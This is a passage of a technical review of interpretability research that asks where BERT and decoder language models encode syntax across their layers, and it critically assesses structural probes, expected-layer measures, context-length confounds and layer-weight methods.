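With four attractors, the classifier on layer 1 is wrong 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so it is evidently following the nearby nouns, all of which have the wrong number. By layer 9, these nouns mislead the classifier in about half of the sentences. The change is gradual. With one attractor, the largest gain from a single layer is 10 points, between layers 4 and 5.

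The paper concludes that BERT needs deeper layers for long-distance agreement, but the best layer only shifts from 8 to 9 as the number of attractors increases. Depth helps more when there is an attractor. Between layers 1 and 8, accuracy rises by 35 points with one attractor and by 5 points with none.

The classifier's results probably understate what BERT has computed. BERT's own output step uses the layer 12 vector at the masked position to choose a verb, and BERT is good at agreement. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested BERT-base on 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where the wrong version has "avoids". BERT scored the grammatical version higher in 984 pairs. These sentences are simpler than many in Linzen's collection, but 98.4% is far above 62.8%. If most of the classifier's training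 sentences had no attractors, training would have done little to steer it away from the nearest-noun rule, even where a better cue was available.

### Tree-shaped and linear roles

Jawahar and colleagues also tested whether a sentence's vector looks more like a set of words with positions in a row or a set of words with positions in a tree. They trained a small network to rebuild BERT's vector for a sentence from its words alone:

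$$\hat{v} = M \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector of word $i$ before any context, and $r_i$ is a learned vector for the word's role. The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which ties the word to its role. The learned matrix $M$ turns the sum into a vector of the right size.

The versions differ in how they define a word's role. One uses the word's position counted from the left, and another uses its position counted from the right. The tree version uses the path to the word from the top of the parse tree, so "LR" stands for the right branch of the left branch. Other versions give all words the same role or use random trees. A definition describes BERT's vectors better if it lets the network rebuild them with a smaller error.

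In layers 1 to 4, counting word positions from the right gives the smallest error or ties for it. From layer 5 on, the parse tree gives the smallest error, 5% lower than left-to-right order at layer 5 and 15% lower at layer 10. Random trees do worse than left-to-right order in all of these layers, so the advantage comes from using the right tree, not merely from tree-shaped roles.

These results suggest a gradual change in the balance between word order and hierarchical structure, with the crossover in BERT-base at around layer 5. They are not strong enough to support the paper's claim that BERT "implicitly implements a tree-based scheme". Left-to-right order does nearly as well as the parse tree even at layer 10, and the description that fits best among six candidates may not be how the model works.

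They also derived a dependency tree for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" from a single attention head in layer 2. The tree correctly linked "keys" to "are", despite the closer noun "cabinet". This was one sentence, and they supplied the root of the tree, but it suggests that some links of this kind form well before layer 5.

### A positional rule against a structural rule

Lin, Tan and Frank (2019), in *Open Sesame*, trained classifiers on sentences that fit two rules equally well, then tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. In their main task, the classifier must find the auxiliary verb of the main clause. The training set has 40,000 sentences such as "the cat will sleep" and "the cat will eat the fish that can swim". In all of them, the main clause's auxiliary is also the first in the sentence, so a classifier can learn either "pick the first auxiliary" or "pick the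 auxiliary of the main clause".

In test sentences like "the cat that can meow will sleep", the positional rule picks "can" and the structural rule picks "will". The classifier is very simple and scores each token from that token's vector alone, so it can only succeed if the vector of "will" already reflects the word's place in the sentence's structure.

Accuracy rises steeply over the first four layers. In BERT-base it is nearly perfect from layer 4 to layer 11, and in both BERT-base and BERT-large it is above 85% after layer 5. Almost all the remaining errors are choices of the first auxiliary. Since the training data didn't favor the structural rule, the high accuracy is good evidence that the structural property is the easier one to read from these layers.

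The classifier may have partly used a local cue. The training sentences include relative clauses after the object, where "can" follows "that" and is not the right answer. A rule such as "reject an auxiliary directly after 'that'" would handle many of the test sentences, but not those with relative clauses that have their own subject, as in "the cat that the dog can chase will sleep", which the paper's grammar also generates. So the shortcut can't explain near-perfect scores by itself.

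A second task, finding the subject noun, gave less consistent results. In training, the subject is always the first noun, as in "the bee can sting". In "the queen bee can sting", the first noun is "queen" but the subject is "bee". BERT-base does almost perfectly on these compounds in its later layers, whereas BERT-large does worse than chance and tends to choose the object. Lin and colleagues couldn't explain this. Both models do poorly on possessives such as "the queen's bee can sting". Lin and colleagues suspect this is because "'s" can also stand for "is", which would make "queen" look like a subject. If so, BERT relies partly on local cues to phrases instead of one consistent structure for the sentence.

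Classifiers trained to find each token from the second to the ninth in newspaper sentences can measure positional information. On layers 1 to 3 of BERT-base, they are nearly perfect at every position. From layer 4 on, accuracy drops sharply for tokens further into the sentence. But in all 12 layers it stays above the level reached with input vectors that lack the position code, so some positional information remains readable up to the top.

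The drop in positional accuracy comes closest of these results to an abrupt change. Its timing agrees with Jawahar and colleagues' scores for BERT-base, in which accuracy on sentence length begins to decline at layer 4 and accuracy on top constituents improves sharply at layer 5. Lin and colleagues suggest that BERT discards position in favor of hierarchical information. The timing fits that explanation, but none of these studies altered one kind of information to see whether the other changed. They also measured position only in BERT-base, so it isn't known whether the drop in BERT-large comes at layer 4 or proportionally deeper, at layer 8.

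Attention changes more slowly. Lin and colleagues measured how a verb's attention divides between its subject and a distractor noun, averaged over all the attention heads in a layer. For one distractor, their score is

$$\mathrm{conf} = -\log_2 \frac{a_{\text{subject}}}{a_{\text{subject}} + a_{\text{distractor}}}$$

where $a$ is the amount of attention the verb pays to each noun. The score is 0 if all of it goes to the subject and 1 if the two nouns get equal shares. Over all layers, the mean for "the cat near the dog does sleep" was 0.97, which corresponds to a share of about 51% for "cat". For "the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep" it was 0.81, or about 57%. The score fell by around 0.06 per layer, with a temporary rise at layer 4, where position also becomes harder to read. Averaging over heads may hide individual heads that track subjects well. But on this measure BERT moves towards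 structure little by little and is still far from ignoring the distractor.

### Recovering a tree from distances

Finding the subject requires only part of a parse. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether BERT's vectors contain the whole dependency tree. In a dependency tree, each word except the root depends on one other word. In "The keys to the cabinet are", "keys" depends on "are", "to" on "keys", and "cabinet" on "to". The tree distance between two words is the number of links between them. "Cabinet" is next to "are" in the sentence but three links away in the tree, while "keys" is only one link away.

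The structural probe learns a matrix $B$ such that the squared distance between two transformed word vectors comes close to their tree distance:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of words $i$ and $j$ at one layer. Training adjusts $B$ to minimize the difference from the true tree distance $d_T$ over all pairs of words in a set of parsed sentences:

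$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

Dividing by $|s|^2$, the number of word pairs in sentence $s$, keeps long sentences from dominating. One matrix has to work for every pair of words in every sentence.

To get a minimum spanning tree, one connects the two closest words, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. Suppose the probe gives these squared distances: "to" and "cabinet" 0.9, "keys" and "to" 1.1, "keys" and "are" 1.2, and everything else above 2. The procedure picks the three correct links. If the probe had instead put "cabinet" and "are" at 1.0 because they are neighbors, that link would come second. Linking "keys" to "are" would then close a loop, so the procedure would skip it and get only two of the three links right.

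The usual score is the percentage of correct links, regardless of their direction. Hewitt and Manning obtained these values on newspaper text:

| Source of the tree | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 |
| Average of ELMo's word vectors, with nearby words counting more | 51.7 |
| ELMo's word vectors passed through an untrained network | 59.8 |
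| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 |

The first row matters for the question of surface cues. Almost half of all links in English connect neighboring words, so word order alone is enough to find nearly 49% of them. BERT-large's net gain over that figure is about two thirds of the remaining links, so its vectors evidently contain a good deal of structure that word order doesn't supply.

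The structural probe's score rises, levels off and slowly declines across the layers. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern in their scores for the main auxiliary. The probe's high scores, at layer 7 of 12 and layers 15 and 16 of 24, are slightly past the middle. Their position agrees better with the mixing weights in Tenney and colleagues' study than with that study's expected layers, since the probe also shows where a tree is most readable.

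BERT's vectors have 768 or 1,024 dimensions, but allowing the probe's transformed vectors more than 64 or 128 didn't improve the trees. That leaves many dimensions for word identity and position, so a layer doesn't have to lose that information to represent the tree.

### Parse trees in next-word predictors

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained the structural probe on every layer of 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, including encoders, decoders and encoder-decoders. Before probing, they subtracted each word's original look-up vector to reduce the influence of word meaning. Tree recovery typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models the best layer was in the first half. The models differ in how evenly the information is spread across layers. In T5 3B, an encoder-decoder, most layers gave poor trees, but layer 13 recovered over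 70% of the links. The paper also found that these trees largely fail to predict a model's grammatical choices.

The peak also falls in the middle when the probe has to recover the type and direction of each link. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, extended the structural probe so that the direction from one word's vector to the other's indicates whether the link is, for instance, "subject of" or "object of". Layer 16 gave the best trees in all three models for which they report a peak:

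| Model | Layers | Links with correct type and direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 70.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 62.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 60.6 |

Layer 16 is halfway up the two decoders but two thirds of the way up BERT-large. The decoders' lower scores are unsurprising because their vectors can't reflect later words.

Work from 2026 adds a little evidence on newer decoders. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) compares tree recovery at each layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after the researchers added a component that feeds parse trees into the model. Recovery improved mainly in the lower and upper layers, as one would expect if the middle layers already contained most of the structure. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers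 and report that earlier reviews place much of the syntactic information in the middle layers. But BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results in their database, so the review is weaker evidence about decoders than its size suggests.

*Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) presents text in which phrases and sentences recur at a fixed rhythm and, instead of recovering trees, counts the MLP neurons whose activity follows that rhythm. It found no common location for these neurons across models. On Chinese text, they were most common in the early layers of Gemma, the middle layers of GPT and the later layers of Llama and GLM. The layers with the most such neurons needn't be the ones from which trees are easiest to recover, since a few neurons could be enough to make a tree recoverable. The fixed rhythm also puts phrase boundaries at predictable positions, so a neuron that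 tracks position could in principle show the same pattern.

To study how syntax trees form across layers, Someya and colleagues divided the trees of simple sentences into the links inside phrases, such as those within "a major stir", and the links between the main verb and the words that depend on it directly. They then used structural probes to compute an expected layer for each part. In BERT-base and BERT-large, the links inside phrases appeared in earlier layers than the links to the main verb. In two sizes of GPT-2, both parts appeared at about the same depth.

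The order in BERT looks like that of a bottom-up parser, but links to the main verb also tend to span more words than links within a phrase, and distance alone could explain why they appear later. The GPT-2 result suggests that not all transformers build small phrases first, although this kind of probe can't track how a decoder revises a parse as new words arrive.

### Word order in the recovered trees

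Word order still affects the trees in the best layers. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested probes from layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large on 80,000 artificial sentences. In some of these, adverbs separate the subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", and there is no second noun that could be mistaken for the subject. Even so, a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. In general, the probes were more likely to link words that were closer together.

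Depth in the tree had a separate effect on the probes' performance. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are adjacent, yet the probes did worse on such pairs when more clauses surrounded them. Word predictability had little effect. On ordinary text, the probes still found far more of the correct links than a method based on word order alone.

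The preference for neighbors could come from the models or from the probes. Short links are so common in ordinary text that a probe trained on it can score well by favoring them, even if the vectors also contain the longer links in a less accessible form. Either way, a high score at layer 16 doesn't show that structure has replaced word order there.

A small test in *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) suggests that the last layers retain structure instead of returning to surface cues. In "John promised Mary to leave", the person leaving is John, although Mary is nearer to the verb. Probes on Qwen3 models could still recover such relations in the final layers, even where the models often answered with the nearer noun.

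## Does the order come from the kind of task or from the examples chosen?

The distance between words affects both the recovery of parse trees and the order in which tasks become readable across BERT's layers. An entity probe often labels a single word, while a coreference probe may have to link words a dozen tokens apart. Coreference may become readable in later layers simply because of this distance.

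Slobodkin and colleagues tested this in BERT-base with seven of the eight original tasks. They left out part of speech, where every example is a single token. They reproduced the 2019 findings but dispute the conclusion that BERT's processing parallels the classical pipeline, because that conclusion assumes that the kind of task (lexical, syntactic or semantic) determines the layer. Tenney and colleagues had already linked the low expected layer of entities to how little context many of them need. Slobodkin and colleagues measured how much such differences between examples matter.

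### Context length

They define context length as the minimum number of tokens a model must process to make a prediction. In practice, they calculate it from the positions of the spans given to the probe. For a task with one span, from token $i_1$ to token $j_1$, the context length is $j_1 - i_1$. For a task with two spans, it is $j_2 - i_1$, the distance from the start of the earlier span to the end of the later one.

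In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the entity "Disney" has a context length of 0. The verb phrase "is a global brand" has a context length of 3, and so does the coreference link between "Disney" and "it". The semantic role that links "The important thing about Disney" to "is" has a context length of 5.

This measure ignores words outside the spans. BERT needs a clue such as "smoked" or "playoffs" to recognize "toronto" as a team, but the context length is still 0. For entities, a greater context length just means a longer name, which may be no harder to label than a short one.

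Slobodkin and colleagues treat context length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of task affects how long the examples are, and their length affects the expected layer. The task may also have a direct effect, which would remain if the examples for two tasks were equally long.

One study tested whether length matters by computing each task's expected layer on short examples only, then gradually raising the length limit. The expected layer rose most clearly for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations.

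They then sorted the examples for the task pairs discussed below into bins by context length: 0–2, 3–5, 6–8, and 9 or more. A bin width of three was the narrowest that kept at least 1% of the examples in each bin. To save computation, they trained each probe on examples of all lengths and sorted only the test examples. Part of the length effect could therefore come from the probes, since a probe trained mostly on short examples may do badly on long ones even when BERT's vectors contain the information needed.

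### How averaging can reverse an order

In every context-length range, dependencies have a lower expected layer than entities. But Slobodkin and colleagues found that dependencies with a context length of 9 or more have a higher expected layer than entities with a context length of 3 to 5.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It can happen whenever two averages give different weights to the same groups. Suppose that two invented tasks, A and B, have these expected layers:

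| Task | Short examples | Long examples | Share of long examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 90% | 6.6 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 10% | 4.4 |

A comes one layer earlier than B for short examples and for long ones. Overall it comes 2.2 layers later, because most of its examples are long:

$$E_A = 0.1 \cdot 3 + 0.9 \cdot 7 = 6.6 \qquad E_B = 0.9 \cdot 4 + 0.1 \cdot 8 = 4.4$$

This calculation assumes that the total gain in score from layer 0 to the top is the same in every bin. The expected layer weights each layer by its gain, so a bin in which context helps more counts for more. If $p_c$ is the share of examples in bin $c$, $G_c$ the total gain there and $E_c$ the bin's expected layer, the overall value is

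$$E = \frac{\sum_c p_c\, G_c\, E_c}{\sum_c p_c\, G_c}$$

If long examples gained twice as much as short ones, A would have an expected layer of about 6.8 and B about 4.7, so the order would still reverse. Even this formula is only approximate for F1 scores. The reversal of dependencies and entities doesn't depend on the assumption, because each task's examples all come from a single bin.

Semantic roles have a higher expected layer than constituents in every range of context length, but the order reverses if all the role examples have a context length of 0 to 2 and all the constituent examples have a context length of 9 or more.

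In both cases, the order at equal length matches the one in Tenney and colleagues' abstract. Controlling for length therefore removes one of the departures from that order in their measurements, the early position of entities. This makes it harder to cite the reversals simply as evidence against the order.

### Comparing tasks at equal length

To compare two tasks with the same mix of lengths, Slobodkin and colleagues used the natural direct effect (NDE), a measure that the computer scientist Judea Pearl described in 2001. For tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$, it is

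$$\mathrm{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \big( E[\ell \mid c, t_2] - E[\ell \mid c, t_1] \big)\, P(c \mid t_1)$$

The expression in brackets is the difference between the tasks' expected layers in length bin $c$. The weight $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of $t_1$'s examples in that bin, so both tasks get the length distribution of $t_1$. Weighting the bins this way also treats the total gain as equal in every bin.

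For the invented tasks, B is one layer later than A in both bins, so the NDE from A to B is 1 with either task's length distribution, while the uncorrected difference is −2.2. In real data, the difference between two tasks varies across bins, so the choice of distribution matters. Slobodkin and colleagues therefore calculated the NDE twice for each pair, once with each task's distribution.

Accounting for example length changed the gaps between tasks and reversed the order of some pairs. One gap grew by 1.24 layers, to more than 50 times its original size, which implies that it was originally only about 0.025 layers. Another shrank by 0.73 layers, or 86%, which is more telling because it implies a fall from about 0.85 layers to about 0.12. Most of the apparent difference between those two tasks came from the lengths of their examples.

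### 196 possible rankings

The NDE still depends on one task's length distribution. Slobodkin and colleagues also compared the expected layers separately within each length range, which avoids choosing a distribution. For any mix of lengths, a task's expected layer falls between its lowest and highest values across these ranges. If these intervals overlap for two tasks, a researcher could make either task come first by choosing suitable examples.

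"Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First" found that seven tasks can appear in 196 different rankings, depending on the examples chosen. In one ranking, the order is constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, relations, entities, coreference and proto-roles.

One objection is that many of these rankings require length distributions not found in ordinary text. Many dependency links connect neighboring words, so a collection in which every link spans nine or more tokens would be very strange. The NDE is somewhat more realistic because each distribution comes from actual data for one of the tasks, but that distribution can be unnatural for the other task. For instance, when entities are given the length distribution of coreference examples, a few very long names can strongly influence the result.

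Varying the mix of lengths produces only 196 of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven tasks, less than 4%, so some pairs must keep the same order under every mix. Semantic roles and coreference appear to be one such pair. Slobodkin and colleagues describe the difference between them as ranging from notable to negligible, and contrast them with pairs that can reverse. If semantic roles always come before coreference, constituents must also come before coreference, because their expected layer is below that of semantic roles in every length range.

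Length therefore doesn't explain the broad order from phrases to coreference, but it makes the positions of neighboring tasks unreliable. One could object that long distances are part of the coreference task, so controlling for them removes part of the task itself. That would justify saying that coreference becomes readable in late layers when the model processes ordinary text, but it wouldn't show that this happens because coreference is semantic.

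### Differences between word classes

The mix of examples matters even within part-of-speech tagging, the task that Slobodkin and colleagues left out. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) found that, in Dutch, information for this task alone was spread over different parts of the network. They concluded that the pipeline "might not be as neat as it seems".

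Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, studied English word classes in BERT-base without training a probe. They masked each of the 55,590 tokens in 3,813 sentences from web reviews, one at a time. For every layer, they passed the vector at the masked position through BERT's output step, which normally receives only the top layer's vector. This technique, known as the logit lens, shows what word the model would predict at an intermediate layer.

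They scored each prediction on whether it was the original word and whether it belonged to the same word class. They applied Tenney and colleagues' formula to the gains from layer to layer. The expected layer was 3.68 for the right class and 5.22 for the right word, compared with 6.5 if the gains were spread evenly over the 12 layers. Accuracy on word class rose mainly in the lower layers, while accuracy on the exact word rose at a roughly steady rate up to the top layer.

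Aoyama and Schneider conclude that this replicates the earlier probing results, with syntax concentrated in lower layers and semantics spread across the model. The result makes it less likely that the early gains for word class are just a product of trained probes. But the comparison between syntax and semantics is loose, because predicting the exact word requires grammar as well as meaning and is much harder than choosing one of 17 word classes.

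The task also differs from part-of-speech probing because here BERT has to infer the class of a hidden word from its context. In Tenney and colleagues' data, the probe could see the word, and it already got 89% of the part-of-speech labels right at layer 0.

The averages conceal large differences between word classes:

| Word class | Example | Expected layer: right class | Expected layer: right word |
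|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | "not" | 1.80 | 2.08 |
| Determiners | "the" | 2.16 | 3.11 |
| Adpositions | "about" | 3.16 | 5.01 |
| Pronouns | "us" | 3.91 | 6.76 |
| Verbs | "fixed" | 3.96 | 6.73 |
| Nouns | "garage" | 3.98 | 7.53 |
| Numerals | "seven" | 5.70 | 6.73 |
| Proper nouns | "Stephanie" | 6.68 | 8.05 |

In BERT-base, the correct word class appears almost five layers later for proper nouns than for particles, a gap of about 41% of the model's depth. The expected layers for all eight of Tenney and colleagues' tasks fall within about 27% of BERT-large's depth. The measurements are too different for a strict comparison, but a text with many names could clearly give a later expected layer for word class than a text with few.

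### The number of plausible words

Aoyama and Schneider suggest that BERT needs more layers when more words could plausibly fill the gap. This fits the finding that BERT predicts determiners, a closed class with few members, earlier than nouns, an open class with thousands. It could also explain why BERT predicts numerals late, since a small set of digits can form endless numbers.

Pronouns don't fit, because there are few of them but their expected layer is about the same as for verbs. One possible explanation is that BERT chooses a pronoun by checking its agreement with the verb, which earlier work had located in higher layers. But this would delay subject pronouns most, and the expected layer is higher for object pronouns (8.08) than for subject pronouns (6.29).

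Aoyama and Schneider give an example that also counts against another explanation, that object pronouns depend more on distant words. In a sentence saying that Stephanie's knowledge of the market "made us feel secure in our decision", "our" is only a few tokens from "us", but BERT doesn't rank "us" first until layer 11.

To test their idea about the number of candidates, they looked at words inside multiword expressions, such as idioms and noun compounds, where the surrounding words should leave fewer options. The expected layer for the right word was lower in 10 of the 14 word classes, as they had predicted, but higher for determiners, adpositions, numerals and interjections. For nouns, it fell from 7.53 to 6.99.

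The expected layer for the right class was higher inside multiword expressions in 9 of the 14 classes, which the hypothesis doesn't explain. The phrase "my garage doors" illustrates one possible reason. With "garage" masked, BERT's top predictions at layer 3 include adjectives such as "own" and "new". By layer 12, most are nouns that fit before "doors", such as "car", "garage" and "apartment". In such cases, predicting the right class may require the meaning of a neighboring word, the reverse of the classical order.

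Aoyama and Schneider call these explanations highly speculative. They also point out that BERT's training prepares only the top layer for the output step. A lower layer may contain the right information in a form that the output step can't use, so a correct prediction that first appears in a late layer doesn't show that earlier layers lacked the information.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a similar experiment on two decoders, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, using the tuned lens, which reduces this problem. The tuned lens adds a small trained conversion for each layer that brings its vectors closer to the form used in the top layer. When the model's final prediction was a determiner, that word first became the top-ranked candidate at around layer 5 on average. For nouns, verbs and adjectives, this happened closer to layer 20.

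This fits the hypothesis about the number of candidates, but it also fits a simpler explanation based on word frequency. "The" is a good guess when a model has little context, so it could rank first in an early layer just because it is common.

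## Do different kinds of information sit in different layers?

Coreference may become readable later than word class even if the two share most of their layers, so the claim that different kinds of information sit in different layers needs its own evidence. Niu and colleagues tested this claim in BERT. They reanalyzed the scores that Jawahar and colleagues and Tenney and colleagues had published, then built a new probe to find which layers and words are useful for each task.

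### Rank correlation between levels and layers

Jawahar and colleagues sorted their ten sentence tests into surface, syntactic and semantic ones. If each level has its own layers in the classical order, a test from a higher level should always peak in a later layer. A rank correlation measures how consistently this happens by comparing the tests two at a time. Sentence length (surface) peaks at layer 3 and subject number (semantic) at layer 6, so this pair fits the order. Top constituents (syntactic) peaks at layer 7, later than subject number, so that pair contradicts the order.

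Niu and colleagues used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. The version that allows for ties is

$$\tau = \frac{A - D}{\sqrt{N_{\text{level}} \cdot N_{\text{layer}}}}$$

Here $A$ is the number of pairs that agree with the order and $D$ the number that disagree. $N_{\text{level}}$ counts the pairs whose tests differ in level, and $N_{\text{layer}}$ counts those whose tests differ in best layer. A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relation, and −1 means a complete reversal.

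The ten tests form 45 pairs. In 31 of them the tests differ in level, and in 40 they differ in best layer. The order is right in 24 pairs and wrong in 3, so

$$\tau = \frac{24 - 3}{\sqrt{31 \cdot 40}} \approx 0.596$$

Without the two surface tests, sentence length and word content, the order is right in 8 pairs and wrong in 3, and the correlation drops to 0.269. Most of the original correlation comes from these two tests, which peak before all the others. Niu and colleagues conclude that only the surface tests are distinguishable by layer. They also assigned each test its own layer, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy. This gave a correlation of 0.455 for all ten tests and 0.049 without the surface tests.

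These low values are weaker evidence against separation than they look, because three syntactic and five semantic tests are too few to rule out a real difference. The labels are also doubtful. One of the paper's reviewers questioned them, and Niu and colleagues agree that three of the tests labelled semantic (tense, subject number and object number) are arguably grammatical.

Moving those three tests to the syntactic group raises the correlation from 0.269 to about 0.60, with ten pairs in the right order, two ties and none in the wrong order. With a separate layer for every test, it rises from 0.049 to about 0.55. Only two semantic tests remain, so this doesn't establish separation either, but it shows that the weak correlation depends on labels that Niu and colleagues don't defend.

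### Average layers for tasks without a location

Across the eight edge-probing tasks, Niu and colleagues found that a task's place in the pipeline order had a Pearson correlation of 0.933 with its expected layer, but only 0.319 with its centre of gravity. With eight tasks, a correlation of 0.319 could easily arise by chance.

The expected layer can be high for a reason other than depth. Suppose a four-layer model's scores are 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 when the probe can see up to layers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every layer adds 5 points, so the expected layer is

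$$\frac{1 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot 5 + 3 \cdot 5 + 4 \cdot 5}{20} = 2.5$$

This looks like a location near layers 2 and 3, although no layer matters more than any other.

If a task's gains were spread evenly across the 24 layers of BERT-large, its expected layer would be 12.5, which is higher than for any of the eight tasks. Most tasks improve mainly in the early layers, so spreading the same gains more evenly would raise the expected layer. A late expected layer may therefore only mean that a task's gains aren't concentrated in particular layers. The data fit this explanation quite well, since tasks later in the pipeline order tend to have more evenly spread gains (the correlation between unevenness and pipeline position is −0.869).

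Niu and colleagues compare the expected layer to torque, the turning force on a lever, because a small gain at a high layer affects it a lot. A one-point gain at layer 20 adds as much to the sum as a ten-point gain at layer 2. They also object that layer numbers only put the layers in order, which would make averaging them a statistical error. This objection seems too strong. BERT's layers all have the same design, so it makes sense to count how many a task needs, even if they don't all contribute equally.

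To avoid multiplying by layer numbers, Niu and colleagues ranked the 24 layers by their gain on each task and calculated Kendall's tau between this ranking and depth. A higher value means that the larger gains are in lower layers. Tau was 0.659 for part of speech and 0.261 for relations, and the correlation between the tasks' values and the pipeline order was −0.793. The general trend therefore also holds on a measure that Niu and colleagues chose themselves. Coreference fits poorly, since its value of 0.428 makes it look shallower than entities or semantic roles.

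None of the eight values is negative, so no task improves mainly in the upper layers. Each task's largest gain comes in the first four layers, and for six of the eight it comes in layer 1. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that different kinds of information sit in separate groups of layers, unless the early gains come mostly from the shortcuts that Tenney and colleagues suspected.

An even spread also helps explain the low correlation for the centre of gravity. Relations and proto-roles have nearly even mixing weights, and without them the approximate values in Tenney and colleagues' chart give a correlation of about 0.86 for the other six tasks. The two measures therefore disagree mainly about tasks that neither can link to particular layers.

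Niu and colleagues propose instead that surface, syntactic and semantic information form parallel "stripes" across the layers, with the semantic stripe the most even. This explains why every task gains something from the early layers and why some tasks keep improving up to the top layer. But the proposal makes few definite predictions, because they don't say how uneven a stripe can be before its information counts as located in particular layers.

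### The GridLoc probe

Tenney and colleagues' mixing weights are the same for every sentence, so they can't show whether BERT handles some sentences in lower layers than others. Niu and colleagues designed a probe called GridLoc that chooses its weights separately for each sentence. It uses the ten SentEval tasks and works in four steps:

1. BERT-base processes the sentence and produces a vector for every token at every layer.
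2. At each layer, a small recurrent network reads the token vectors and gives each token a weight. The weights sum to one, and the weighted average of the vectors represents the sentence at that layer.
3. The probe gives each layer a weight and combines the layer averages into a single vector.
4. An MLP predicts the label from this vector.

In symbols, the two averages are

$$\hat{h}^{(\ell)} = \sum_t a_t^{(\ell)} h_t^{(\ell)} \qquad\qquad \tilde{h} = \sum_\ell b^{(\ell)} \hat{h}^{(\ell)}$$

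where $a_t^{(\ell)}$ is the weight of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $b^{(\ell)}$ is the weight of the layer. Training adjusts the weighting networks and the MLP together. A high layer weight then suggests that the layer was useful for that sentence.

Niu and colleagues trained the probe with 20 random seeds per task and recorded the weights after each of 30 passes through the training data, giving 600 measurements per task. The correlation between a task's level and its top layer was 0.503 across all tasks and 0.134 when syntactic tasks were compared with semantic ones.

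The 600 measurements make the result more reliable for these ten tasks, but they don't add new tasks, and the disputed labels for tense and number remain. The early epochs may also have weakened the correlation, since in one run the paper shows, the layer weights didn't settle until about epoch 15.

The top layer varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 2.4 layers for tense, 1.6 for odd man out and 0.6 for tree depth. The syntactic tests in Jawahar and colleagues' study peaked only 1.3 layers before the semantic ones on average. If individual sentences vary this much, a difference of one or two layers between averages doesn't amount to separate regions.

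Some of the variation comes from the probe, however. For bigram shift, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. The probe gave layer 12 the most weight for a noticeable group of sentences with the first seed but not with the second. BERT's vectors were identical in both runs, so the difference must come from training the probe. This makes GridLoc's layer weights less reliable as evidence for either account.

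### Stable words and the tree-depth exception

The token weights were much more stable. For nearly every sentence, the probe gave most weight to the same token at all layers, usually for an obvious reason. That token was the verb or an ending such as "-ed" for tense, the subject noun or its ending for subject number, the conjunction between the clauses for coordination inversion, and the target word itself, such as "clay", for word content.

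These patterns support the idea that different kinds of information are present in parallel, since a verb's vector can show its tense at any depth. They also show that good scores on some "syntactic" tests don't necessarily require a parse. For top constituents, the probe concentrated on the first one or two words of the sentence, which often suggest how the rest will continue.

Tree depth was the only exception, because the preferred word changed with the layer. Prepositions received their highest weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0, pronouns at 6.7 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues point out that the training labels contained only tree depths, so the differences between word classes must have come from BERT's vectors. They also see this as a problem for the pipeline account, since prepositions and nouns belong to the same step of the pipeline but their weights peak at different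 layers.

It is less clear whether the information about each word class is located at those layers. The token weights at each layer sum to one, so they only compare words within that layer. A preposition can receive a high weight at layer 3 because the other words there are less useful for judging tree depth, even if its own vector is equally informative at layer 8. Prepositions may also just be a convenient cue, because each one usually opens another phrase. Niu and colleagues say that the connection to tree depth is unclear.

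### Why layer weights can mislead

Niu and colleagues prefer attention weights to accuracy because small differences in accuracy can reflect chance or the quality of the probe. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether these weights explain a model's behavior. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, identified a more specific problem with weights on layers.

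If one layer's vectors are a fifth as long as another's, that layer needs five times the weight to contribute equally. In XLNet, a relative of BERT with a different training task, the look-up vectors are far shorter than those of later layers. Earlier researchers concluded from the large probe weights on these vectors that XLNet relies on them heavily for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the weights may only have compensated for the vectors' shortness.

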